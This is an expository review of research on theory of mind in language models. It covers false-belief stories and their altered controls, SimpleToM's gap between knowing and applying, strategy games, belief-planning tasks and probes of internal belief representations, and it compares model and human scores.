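Much of the dispute about theory of mind in language models is about how they handle small changes to a story, like the aunt's phone call to Maria.

### One story and its controls

The psychologist Michal Kosinski set off the dispute in 2023 with the first version of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, which he published in final form in 2024. His critic Ullman quotes one of Kosinski's stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). A bag is full of popcorn but is labeled "chocolate." Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see into it, reads the label.

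The model then completes three sentences. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, gave the same answers an adult would. In the first sentence, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, and GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. The second is about what Sam believes is in the bag, and "chocolate" got 99%. In the third, she is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating what she thinks is in it, and "chocolate" got 82%.

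One story proves little, because a crude rule can also produce the right word. The tester can help expose such rules by swapping the two foods, or by letting Sam look inside so that her belief becomes true. The table shows how three rules would do on the sentence about Sam's belief.

| Version of the story | What Sam believes | "Name what the label says" | "Name what the bag holds" | "Always say chocolate" |
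|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn labeled "chocolate" | Chocolate | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Chocolate labeled "popcorn" | Popcorn | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Popcorn labeled "chocolate"; Sam looks inside | Popcorn | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Chocolate labeled "popcorn"; Sam looks inside | Chocolate | Wrong | Right | Right |

Every rule gets two out of four. On the false-belief versions alone, however, a model that just repeats the label would get full marks.

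### Kosinski's forty tasks and Ullman's alterations

Kosinski wanted stories that no model could have read. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for him. Some were about containers with unexpected contents, like Sam's bag, and the others were about objects that someone moves while the owner is away.

The scores Kosinski reported changed a good deal between versions of his study. *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) cites the early figures of 90% for GPT-3.5 and 95% for GPT-4. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026) describes the final study, which covered 11 models and added closely matched true-belief controls and reversed versions to every task. The oldest models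 solved none of the tasks, GPT-3.5 solved about 20% and GPT-4 solved 75%, roughly what six-year-olds had managed in earlier research. The controls are probably the main reason GPT-3.5's score fell so far. Kosinski thought something like theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of better language skills, though he allowed that the models might be using strategies unlike a person's.

Ullman had meanwhile altered the stories by hand. In one original, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too, and then John comes back. Ullman tested GPT-3.5 on four altered versions of this story and four of the story about Sam's bag, and it got all eight wrong.

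| Change to the story | Wrong belief that GPT-3.5 favored | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
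| The cat is on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

Mark's phone call is the aunt's confession over again, and GPT-3.5 took no account of it.

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine answered a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but failed completely on 213 × 261, people would conclude that it had memorized the times tables, not that it had learned 99% of multiplication. This is a good argument against GPT-3.5, but Ullman's evidence was limited. He reported one story for each change, tested one model, and gave none of the stories to people. The model's answers also changed for reasons unrelated to beliefs. When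 the bag was transparent and the sentence was about what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 correctly favored popcorn, but an accidental extra space before one sentence switched it back to chocolate.

Natalie Shapira and colleagues (2023) then tested such changes more systematically. GPT-4 had done well on Kosinski's tasks, but it was right on only 18.8% of stories with a mislabeled transparent container, so the problem was not limited to one weak model.

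### The missing step

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find exactly where GPT-4 went wrong. In their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Across 14 stories, each run 20 times, GPT-4 was right 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

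They then added one hint at a time. Writing "see-through" or adding that anyone can see inside made no difference. GPT-4's score rose to 40% when they added that Anna looks at the container, and to 90% when they added that she looks and recognizes what is inside. A version in which she recognizes what the label says produced only 27%, so a longer story was not enough in itself. A version in which she "visualizes" the contents produced 56%, which suggests that not just any mention of her mental life was enough. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% even with the best hint.

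Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks at ice cream recognizes it, a piece of common sense that the rest of the reasoning depends on. This is partly convincing, but a story which states that Anna recognized the ice cream comes close to stating her belief. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could work out what Anna wants when given her belief, and that it struggled to infer the belief from what she could see. Most psychologists would count that inference as part of theory of mind.

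*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a published reply to Kosinski, accepts that his controls deal with simple rules of thumb, but argues that researchers should also test for learned associations, as they do with animals. A chimpanzee may avoid a rival who is facing the food because it knows what the rival can see, or because it has been bitten before by rivals facing the food. Only a variety of tests can separate the two explanations.

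### Irony, hints and awkward remarks

False belief is only one part of understanding people. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave a wider set of tests to 1,907 people and to models from OpenAI's GPT and Meta's LLaMA2 families. GPT-4 did as well as people, and sometimes better, on tests of false beliefs, hints and misdirection. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 also beat people on irony.

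GPT-4 did badly on the faux pas test. In a typical item, a guest tells her hostess that the curtains, which turn out to be new, are hideous. To see that the remark was a blunder and not an insult, the reader has to judge that the guest did not know they were new. Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and found that GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it, since the story never states what the guest knew. LLaMA2 had scored higher than people on the same test, but apparently only because it tended to assume ignorance whether or not the story supported it. The test had therefore underrated GPT-4 and overrated LLaMA2, which nobody could have told from the total scores.

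Jones and colleagues put together six tests and gave them to people and models in the same wording. They chose a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had not trained on human ratings, to find out how well a model could do from exposure to language alone.

| Test | Material | People | People's score | GPT-3's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 12 stories in 16 versions each | 613 | 83% | 74% |
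| Beliefs about beliefs | 4 stories, up to seven levels | 66 | 84% | 73% |
| Unstated feelings in a Hemingway story | 8 questions | 227 | 46% | 62% |
| Strange Stories (lies, sarcasm, bluffs) | 24 stories | 28 | 86% | 83% |
| Hints | 16 pairs of stories | 69 | 63% | 50% |
| What "some" implies | 40 stories, two experiments | 242 | 59% and 73% | 25% and 45% |

GPT-3 did best at explaining why characters felt or spoke as they did. It did worst when it had to use what a speaker knows to work out what the speaker means. Someone who remarks that it's cold in here may want the heater on, but not if he knows the heater is broken. GPT-3 treated every such remark as a request, whereas people's answers did depend on what the speaker knew. Even so, people scored only 63%, and the gap between their score and GPT-3's could be due to chance.

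The human scores also need careful interpretation. The analysis excluded 513 of the 1,156 people who took the false-belief test because they could not correctly report where the object had been at the start or the end, so the 83% covers only people who were paying attention. But participants had to answer from memory on a new page, while a model has the whole story in its input.

Findings that models fail at reasoning about beliefs about beliefs can quickly become outdated. A test question might require the reader to work out that Anne knows that Bob believes that Charlie saw something. GPT-3 performed better than chance up to four levels and at chance beyond five, while people stayed above chance at all seven. GPT-3 did not have this difficulty with nested facts that did not involve minds, such as whose sister takes biology with whom. Winnie Street and colleagues (2024) later tested models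 up to the sixth order and found that GPT-4 performed at the level of adults, with Google's Flan-PaLM close behind.

### Memorized items

Many of these tests are decades old. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that the items Strachan and colleagues took from earlier research were probably in GPT-4's training data, so the model might have recalled the correct answers. Researchers have tested this possibility in several ways.

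The simplest way is to write new items, as Kosinski's assistant did. Jones and colleagues wrote new stories for the test about "some." For the other five tests, they ran a check designed to detect whether a model has seen a dataset, and found no sign that GPT-3 had. Max van Duijn and colleagues (2023) compared performance more directly by giving 11 models the original stories, versions with different names and places, and new stories that called for the same inference. The seven models with post-training did about as well on all three and matched or beat children aged seven to ten, while the four base models' scores fell slightly.

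Word-for-word memory therefore explains little of the success. But a model might still have learned the general plan of a test, and a new story that follows the same plan can't rule that out. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) assembled 46 kinds of test, some familiar from earlier work on models and others new to it. Scores on the familiar kinds cluster between 90% and 100%, while scores on the new ones range much lower. Not all the new kinds are harder for people. The yummy-yucky task, for example, tests the understanding that another person may like a food you find disgusting. Children master this before they understand false beliefs, yet the 22 models averaged about 60%, compared with about 95% on a familiar test of wanting several things at once. Familiarity is the most likely reason, although the study did not isolate its effect.

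### Reasoning models on rewritten items

The strongest case for progress comes from models that write out intermediate steps. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested four of them and ran Anthropic's Claude with its reasoning switched off. The models made almost no mistakes on standard false-belief stories. Because Ullman's altered items have been public since 2023, de Haan and colleagues wrote a new story for each of his changes.

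A correct answer with a sound reason earned full marks, and a near miss earned half. The table averages the scores over the 14 reported questions.

| Model | Moved object in plain view (4 questions) | All other changes (10 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 90% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 85% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0% | 70% |

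The changes that made GPT-3.5 fail thus mostly stopped causing wrong answers, and reasoning accounts for part of the improvement. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer, pointing out that Jake had just put the toys there, and received half marks.

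De Haan and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the model already had the ability, and that reasoning helps it find the right path to an answer more reliably rather than giving it a new kind of social reasoning. They draw on earlier research in mathematics and programming, which found that this sort of training mainly helps a model reach answers that its base model could already reach occasionally. Their interpretation is reasonable but untested, since they did not test any base models themselves. If it is right, the ability comes mostly from pretraining, which strengthens the case that AI can learn about people from text.

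The zeros come from two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. The expected answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because he can see the flower there. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude calls this a classic false-belief task and concludes that he will look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change to the classic task is trivial only to someone who can picture the scene.

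The first of two other possible explanations is that the item is ambiguous. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room, but the new version leaves this out and repeats that Adu doesn't know what happened. Many people might answer that Adu expects the flower to be on the chest when he walks in, but nobody tested the item on people.

The second is that reasoning models are too ready to see a false belief. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) on reworded stories about moved objects. OpenAI's o1-preview was right on 100% of the false-belief questions but only 36% of the true-belief ones. For o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, more reasoning shifted the mistakes from one kind of question to the other:

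| Reasoning effort (o3-mini) | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

Longer reasoning did not have this effect on o1, which got somewhat better at true beliefs. But anyone who had tested o3-mini only on false beliefs would have concluded that it had improved greatly. The old worry about shallow cues therefore still applies. GPT-3.5 relied on the label, and some later models seem to rely on the story's resemblance to a psychologist's trick question.

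### How much language statistics explain

The same stories can also be used to study people. If human readers judged beliefs only by the patterns of words they had met, a model of those patterns should predict their answers. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* with 41 models whose weights are public. They reused the 192 false-belief passages and the data from 613 human participants from the work with GPT-3. In half of the passages the character sees the object move, so a model that always assumes a false belief scores 50%.

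The average model scored 56.4% and the best 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The researchers then used each model's probabilities to predict the human answers. For every model, adding what the character had seen improved the predictions. People were therefore using something about the character's knowledge that none of the models had captured.

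One change in wording did affect people and models alike. Both are more likely to name the old, wrong place when a story breaks off at "John thinks the book is in the …" than when it breaks off at "John looks for the book in the …" The size of this effect in people is almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. English speakers often use "thinks" when they doubt what follows, and a reader could learn this usage from text alone.

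Trott and colleagues also addressed the objection that finishing sentences may be an unfair test for models with post-training, which are trained to answer questions. Rewriting the passages as questions raised these models' average from 59.4% to 62% but did not improve the best ones. Size mattered more, with each tenfold increase associated with a gain of about eight points. At that rate, one more tenfold increase would bring the best model roughly level with people, but the much larger models that the researchers ran separately scored no higher than 73.4%.

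These results set a lower limit on what models can learn from text. They exclude the strongest commercial models, because their makers disclose too little about their training, and they score a model's immediate guess at a word, without letting it reason first. A skeptic can fairly add that the tested models were trained on far more words than any person encounters in a lifetime and still did worse than people.

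### Strange Stories with fewer clues

Readers of the Strange Stories, which the psychologist Francesca Happé wrote in 1994, have to give an explanation in their own words. In one story, the Red army has captured a soldier from the Blue army and wants to know whether his tanks are by the sea or in the mountains. His captors are sure he will lie, but he truthfully tells them that the tanks are in the mountains. Readers have to explain why. A full answer mentions the double bluff, in which he expects his captors to disbelieve him and search by the sea. Answering that he wants to save the tanks gets half marks, and answering that he was scared gets none.

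Babarczy and colleagues changed the stories by removing helpful clues, such as the statement that the prisoner's captors expect him to lie, or by adding distractions, such as a concussion he suffered in the fighting. They tested five models and 30 students. Some stories were about minds, and others were about physical causes or animals, including invented ones.

GPT-4o, the strongest model, did not differ reliably from the students, and neither kind of change reliably lowered its score. The other four models did worse overall. Removing clues lowered the scores of the three smallest much more than it lowered people's, which suggests they had relied on the stories to state things explicitly. Distractions did not lower any model's score more than people's. GPT-4o and the students both did worst on the invented animals, about which neither had any background knowledge.

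The study has weak points. Only about ten people read each version of the stories, and they were Hungarian students working in English. The tank story is well known, and deleting a few of its sentences does not make it new. The published comparison of the changes also pools all the stories, so we can't tell from it whether the missing clues mattered more in stories about a mind. Still, removing clues is a better test of reliance on shallow cues than changing names, and at least one model passed it.

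### Feelings, sight and the embodiment objection

Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, whose scores on emotions, desires and non-literal remarks mostly fell between 80% and 95%. On tests of what another person can see or otherwise perceive, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, even though human judges agreed on every answer. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, scored 96% on hidden emotions, such as a child smiling over a disappointing present, but only 62% on whether a person knows something, given what that person has been able to see. These results are nearly the reverse of what we should expect if understanding people requires a body, because models should then do worst on hunger, fear, shame and love, which Dreyfus thought a person grasps through bodily need.

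The adult homesigners in Nicaragua showed the opposite pattern. They were good at judging what others could see but poor at reasoning about false beliefs. People apparently learn the first skill by watching others and the second through language. Writers write at length about what their characters feel but seldom describe what someone can see from a particular position.

Tong and colleagues attribute the weakness to a lack of perception and a body. They may be right, but their method also put the models at a disadvantage by making them answer with a single letter, which kept them from working through the layout of a room. For one test of spatial viewpoint, the researchers produced new items by swapping nouns in five templates, so a model that misread one layout would miss many questions. Training on images or step-by-step reasoning could also improve a model's grasp of who can see what, without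 giving it hunger or fatigue. The newest models in any of these studies date from late 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

Good scores on stories about feelings weaken the embodiment objection if it claims that a system without a body can't predict what people feel. DeepSeek R1, a text-only model with no body, could explain the sarcasm of a father who walks into a kitchen covered in flour and remarks how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini answered that he had not noticed the mess. A good score is not evidence that a model has ever felt embarrassment.

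Stories also leave out the hardest part of Dreyfus's problem, since the man at the races had to notice that an item in the obituary column bore on his bet. Whoever writes a story test has already removed nearly everything irrelevant. Sam's story contains a bag, some popcorn, a label and little else. Adding two stray facts, about a concussion and some fast tanks, makes the task only slightly more like real life. A test called FANToM goes further, with long conversations that people leave and rejoin, so that each of them has heard a different part. Jones and colleagues cite a human score of 87.5% on its hardest measures, against 26.6% for the best model of 2023. Kim and colleagues later found that o1-preview answered every question correctly for 44% of the conversations. This all-or-nothing scoring is severe. A model that answered each of six questions correctly 90% of the time, with independent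 errors, would pass only 53% of the conversations. But people are scored the same way, and in life missing one remark can be enough to misjudge who knows what.

Finally, the model in a story test only reads about people. Sam does not react to its answer, and the model never has to act on what it has inferred. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead used strategy games, in which players must act on their inferences.

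## Tests of using knowledge about another mind

Describing what is in another person's mind and using that knowledge are separate abilities, and most story tests measure only the first. A man who knows that nobody has told his wife about her surprise party, and would say so if asked, may still ask her what time the guests are coming.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, set out what a model would need in order to have a theory of mind in the full sense. On their account, such a theory is a set of principles about how beliefs and desires cause actions, which can be used both to predict actions and to infer the beliefs and desires behind them. For example, a model with such a theory could predict that Jason will go to the basket if he wants an apple and thinks the apples are there. It could also infer what he wants or believes from seeing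 him go to the basket, and the two answers should be consistent. The principles should also carry over to situations that differ only on the surface, such as choosing a film instead of a fruit. They need not be the principles humans use, since a model could have an odd theory of people and still apply it consistently. The theory is of little use, though, unless it also guides what the model does.

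### Moldy chips

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone lacks a piece of information. In one, the chips in a can of Pringles have gone moldy, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket checkout. The story never mentions what she sees or thinks. The model then answers three questions: whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

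Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. A later version of the study added models up to GPT-5.

| Model | Date | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
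| o1-preview | September 2024 | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | February 2025 | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing on a two-way question would score about 50%, so it can't explain a score of 15%. GPT-4o regularly called the purchase unreasonable, which it would be for a shopper who knew about the mold. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that a snake is dangerous and predicted that the neighbor would keep away and alert animal control.

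The word "reasonable" may explain part of the low scores, because buying moldy chips is a bad outcome whatever Mary knew. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, and none scored above 30%. The question about what Mary will do doesn't have this ambiguity, and most models did poorly on it too.

The models did much better when the prompt drew attention to what Mary knew. When Gu and colleagues put each model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 49.5% to 82.8% on behavior and from 15.3% to 42.2% on judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores rose to 96.9% and 84.1%. A general instruction to think step by step helped GPT-4o less (62.8% and 39.2%) than one that also told it to consider what each person is aware of (87.4% and 86.7%).

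So these models could often work out what follows from Mary's ignorance, but they failed to identify it as relevant. This is a small version of Dreyfus's problem of the jockey's mother, with only two sentences to consider.

Newer models have not steadily closed the gap. GPT-5 scored about 20 points lower than o1-preview on both behavior and judgment, although it came out almost a year later. Gu and colleagues did not try the reminders on reasoning models, so we don't know whether a reminder would have been enough for GPT-5.

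*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) found the same pattern in small models that anyone can download. Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, scored 99.4% on what the person knows, 28.9% on behavior and 26.2% on judgment. A reminder raised its behavior score to 63.2%. Showing the model one solved question from the same kind of scenario raised its behavior score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score to 14.0%, so the example may have taught it a pattern of answers rather than to consider what people know. Gu and colleagues had reported 54.6% on judgment for the same model. The 28-point difference suggests that exact scores depend a good deal on how researchers pose and mark the questions, though both teams found a large gap between identifying what a person knows and applying that knowledge.

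### Fruit and films

Muchovej and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's predictions carry over between two problems with the same structure. They used the version from May 2024 and ran the tests that November.

| | Containers | Film festival |
|---|---|---|
| The options | A box next to Jason, or a basket about 50 steps away | A screening in 5 minutes, or one in 90 minutes |
| What each may offer | Apples, oranges or both | Action, romance or action-romance |
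| Why he may be wrong | Both containers are closed or covered | He does not speak the local language |
| What he likes | One fruit or both | One genre or both |
| Cost of the second option | Walking | Waiting |
| The question | Which container will he open? | Which screening will he attend? |

In place of human judgments, the researchers used rules from earlier work on how people predict each other. Under these rules, Jason takes the nearer option unless he thinks it holds only things he dislikes and the other holds something he likes. He should open the box in 23 of the 27 possible combinations of beliefs and likes (85%), so a model that always answered "box" would appear to do very well.

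On the container problem, GPT-4o agreed better with the full rules than with any simpler version, including "always the box." It sometimes correctly predicted that Jason would cross the room. On the film problem it was still closest to the full rules, but the agreement was weaker, and the next best match was a rule that ignored beliefs. If GPT-4o had used the same principles for both problems, its predictions for the two should have matched almost perfectly, but their correlation was only 0.48. When GPT-4o had to work backwards from an action, its conclusions about beliefs correlated fairly well across the two problems (0.78), but its conclusions about likes hardly did (0.18).

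The two problems are not quite equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can pick an apple out of a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action-romance. If the later film is pure action, he could sensibly wait for it, yet under the rules he watches the earlier one. This directly affects only a few of the 27 cases, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. No people took either test, and their answers might not have matched perfectly either.

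Another test in the study avoids this problem because it stays within one setting. For example, if GPT-4o was told that Jason walked past the box to the basket and concluded that he likes oranges, the researchers checked whether it would predict that he goes to the basket when told that he likes oranges. A model with any consistent theory, however strange, would pass, but GPT-4o often failed in both settings. This is good evidence that the May 2024 version of GPT-4o did not base its answers on a single theory. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to be similar, but they tested only this one.

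### An opponent who always plays rock

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken." They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behavior to them. Researchers can usually assume that the first leads to the second in people, but Riemer and colleagues think nobody should assume this about language models.

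Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who makes the same move every time. A win scores 1 point, a tie 0, and a loss −1. Llama 2 70B Chat, from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 92.1% of the time. Yet its play fell 0.86 points per round short of perfect, hardly better than choosing at random, which falls 1.0 short. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have fallen only 0.12 short. Mixtral 8x7B, also from 2023, predicted 96.7% of moves correctly and fell 0.54 short.

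This result shows that a model can predict well without using its predictions to choose its actions, but it is weak evidence about understanding minds, because an opponent who always plays rock has no changing beliefs to work out. Llama 3 70B, from April 2024, also had trouble choosing a reply when there was nothing left to infer about the other player. When the researchers told it what the opponent was about to play, it still fell 0.24 short. A simple program that learned the game from scratch fell only 0.08 short.

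Training in step-by-step reasoning largely removed this failure. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, fell only 0.07 short against the unchanging opponent. Yet when asked to predict the opponent's moves, it got just 63.7% right, so it could play well against a pattern it couldn't reliably describe. In the same game, it fell 0.91 short when the opponent's move depended on the model's.

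Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction is enough where an AI only supplies insights and a person makes the decisions. "Broken" is therefore too strong a word for the benchmarks. A fairer claim is that a prediction score can't replace a test of how an AI acts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the same problem the "knowing-doing gap."

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4, in October 2026 against opponents that do have something like beliefs. In each round of their hide-and-seek game, both players choose one of two places. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The opponents are programs that estimate what the other player will do and update the estimate after each round, so the researchers know exactly what each program's estimate is.

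When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's current beliefs, it chose the best move in 96.3% of 54 decisions, compared with 66.7% without them. When it had to work out what the opponent expected from the record of play, its estimates were further from the truth than a constant answer of 50% would have been. In live matches, having GPT-5.4 write down a forecast and the best reply before moving raised its score as hider by 9 points over 50 rounds, but made no reliable difference to its score as seeker.

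In the story about Mary, earlier models knew what she was unaware of but failed to use that knowledge. GPT-5.4 used a belief well once it had one, but had more trouble discovering it. However, the opponents were programs that updated mathematically, and that kind of updating appears in text far less often than human hopes and suspicions do.

### Creating a belief by acting

Planning theory of mind means finding out what another person knows and wants, then choosing actions that will change that person's mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports persuasion experiments in the MindGames line of work. It calls most earlier tests "spectatorial" because the model only watches. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026), Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues had models change beliefs without talking to anyone.

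The model receives a list of goals and can move people and objects between rooms, put objects into containers, or change settings such as a laptop's charge. In one example, the goals are that Olivia is in the cafeteria, the laptop is at reception, and Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. The model can take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. If it moves the laptop before she leaves, she sees where it goes. Harder goals concern what one person believes about another's belief, or combine several beliefs.

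The test had 600 tasks, built from 120 sets of goals in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Of the 600 tasks, 440 involved a false belief. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goals come true and asked the models questions about it. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. Forty people tried the acting version. The table covers the false-belief tasks.

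| | Date | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| People | 2026 | Not tested | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 7.3% | 0.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions and the worst of the four newer models at acting, which supports Riemer and colleagues' warning. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. It completed 74 tasks whose matching questions it had failed. This may be because an agent can choose a plan whose effects are easy to follow, while the questions come with a fixed story.

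The two Haiku models achieved more than 85% of the goals that involved only true beliefs, but almost none that involved a false one. A model can often give someone a true belief just by letting them see what is there, but to give them a false one, it has to control what they miss. The true-belief scores alone would therefore have been very misleading.

There is some reason for caution about GPT-5's lead over people. The participants were online workers paid about £9 an hour, and they dragged pictures around a screen while the models worked in text. People had done badly in a pilot version that used text, so the interface clearly mattered. GPT-5's success rate also varied more between settings than people's did, even though the settings differed only in the names of people, places and objects.

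The task also leaves out much of what makes people hard to influence. The characters go wherever the model sends them. They believe exactly what they have seen and never guess that someone might have moved the laptop. The model is given these rules in advance, so it doesn't need to find out what Olivia thinks. GPT-5 can therefore plan around a belief when it has been given the causes, which is an important part of planning theory of mind. The practice objection is about the other part, discovering how a particular person will respond.

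### Inconsistent people and older models

Defenders of language models can reply that people don't always use what they know either. Ian Apperly, a psychologist whom Gu and colleagues cite, describes a laboratory task in which people often fail to allow for what someone else cannot see. Knowing where an object is can also distort adults' judgments of where someone else will look for it, a bias called the curse of knowledge. One paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a test of this bias in OpenAI models. GPT-5 showed no bias, assigning a probability of about 100% to the container that fitted the character's belief. GPT-4o was erratic, assigning that container 43% without information about the object's location and about 77% with it, the reverse of the human bias.

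This reply works against the demand for perfect consistency, which Muchovej and colleagues come close to making, but it works less well for Mary and her chips. Gu and colleagues tested people on 50 of their stories, and people's scores fell much less than the models' did from the first question to the other two. Only one person answered each question, though, and the stories were bound to suit people because the researchers had kept only those whose predicted behavior three human judges all accepted. Still, a person who realizes that Mary can't know about the mold would rarely expect her to report it.

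GPT-5's accuracy also depended heavily on the form of the question. It made no mistakes when asked where someone would look for a moved object, a familiar question in psychology, but it was wrong about a third of the time when asked what people like Mary would do next.

The other reply is that most of these models are old. This is a strong objection to the rock, paper, scissors results from 2023 and to any general conclusion drawn from GPT-4o, which was almost two years old when Muchovej and colleagues published. It is weaker against *SimpleToM*, where scores did not rise steadily with newer models, though the latest of them dates from August 2025. If reasoning mostly helps a model reach answers it could already reach sometimes, as de Haan and colleagues suggested, newer models might close the gap simply by taking what Mary knows into account more often.

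Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. A model may lack the ability to get from a belief to a prediction, or it may have the ability but not use it reliably. The gains from reminders favor the second explanation. But a reminder also points out which fact matters, and Saxena and colleagues accept that a higher score after such help does not prove the model already had the knowledge. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the network represents Mary's ignorance of the mold while wrongly predicting that she will report it.

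## What happens inside the model

To find out whether a model represents Mary's ignorance of the mold, researchers have to look at the computation behind its answer. A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. It predicts the next fragment from the final numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, small units that bring information from earlier fragments to later ones. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which anyone can download, has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 in all. Anyone with a copy can read every activation and change activations while the model runs.

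### Reading a belief with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact off the activations. The usual kind computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations from one part of the network, w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers fit w and b on some stories and test the probe on others.

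In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) followed each of a set of stories with a statement about it. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. The statement is about what the pitcher contains. The researchers used one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

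| Statement | Does Noor see the swap? | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher holds almond milk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The pitcher holds oat milk | Yes | No | No |
| The pitcher holds almond milk | No | Yes | No |
| The pitcher holds oat milk | No | No | Yes |

In Mistral-7B, a small model with about seven billion adjustable numbers, probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers got it right more than 80% of the time.

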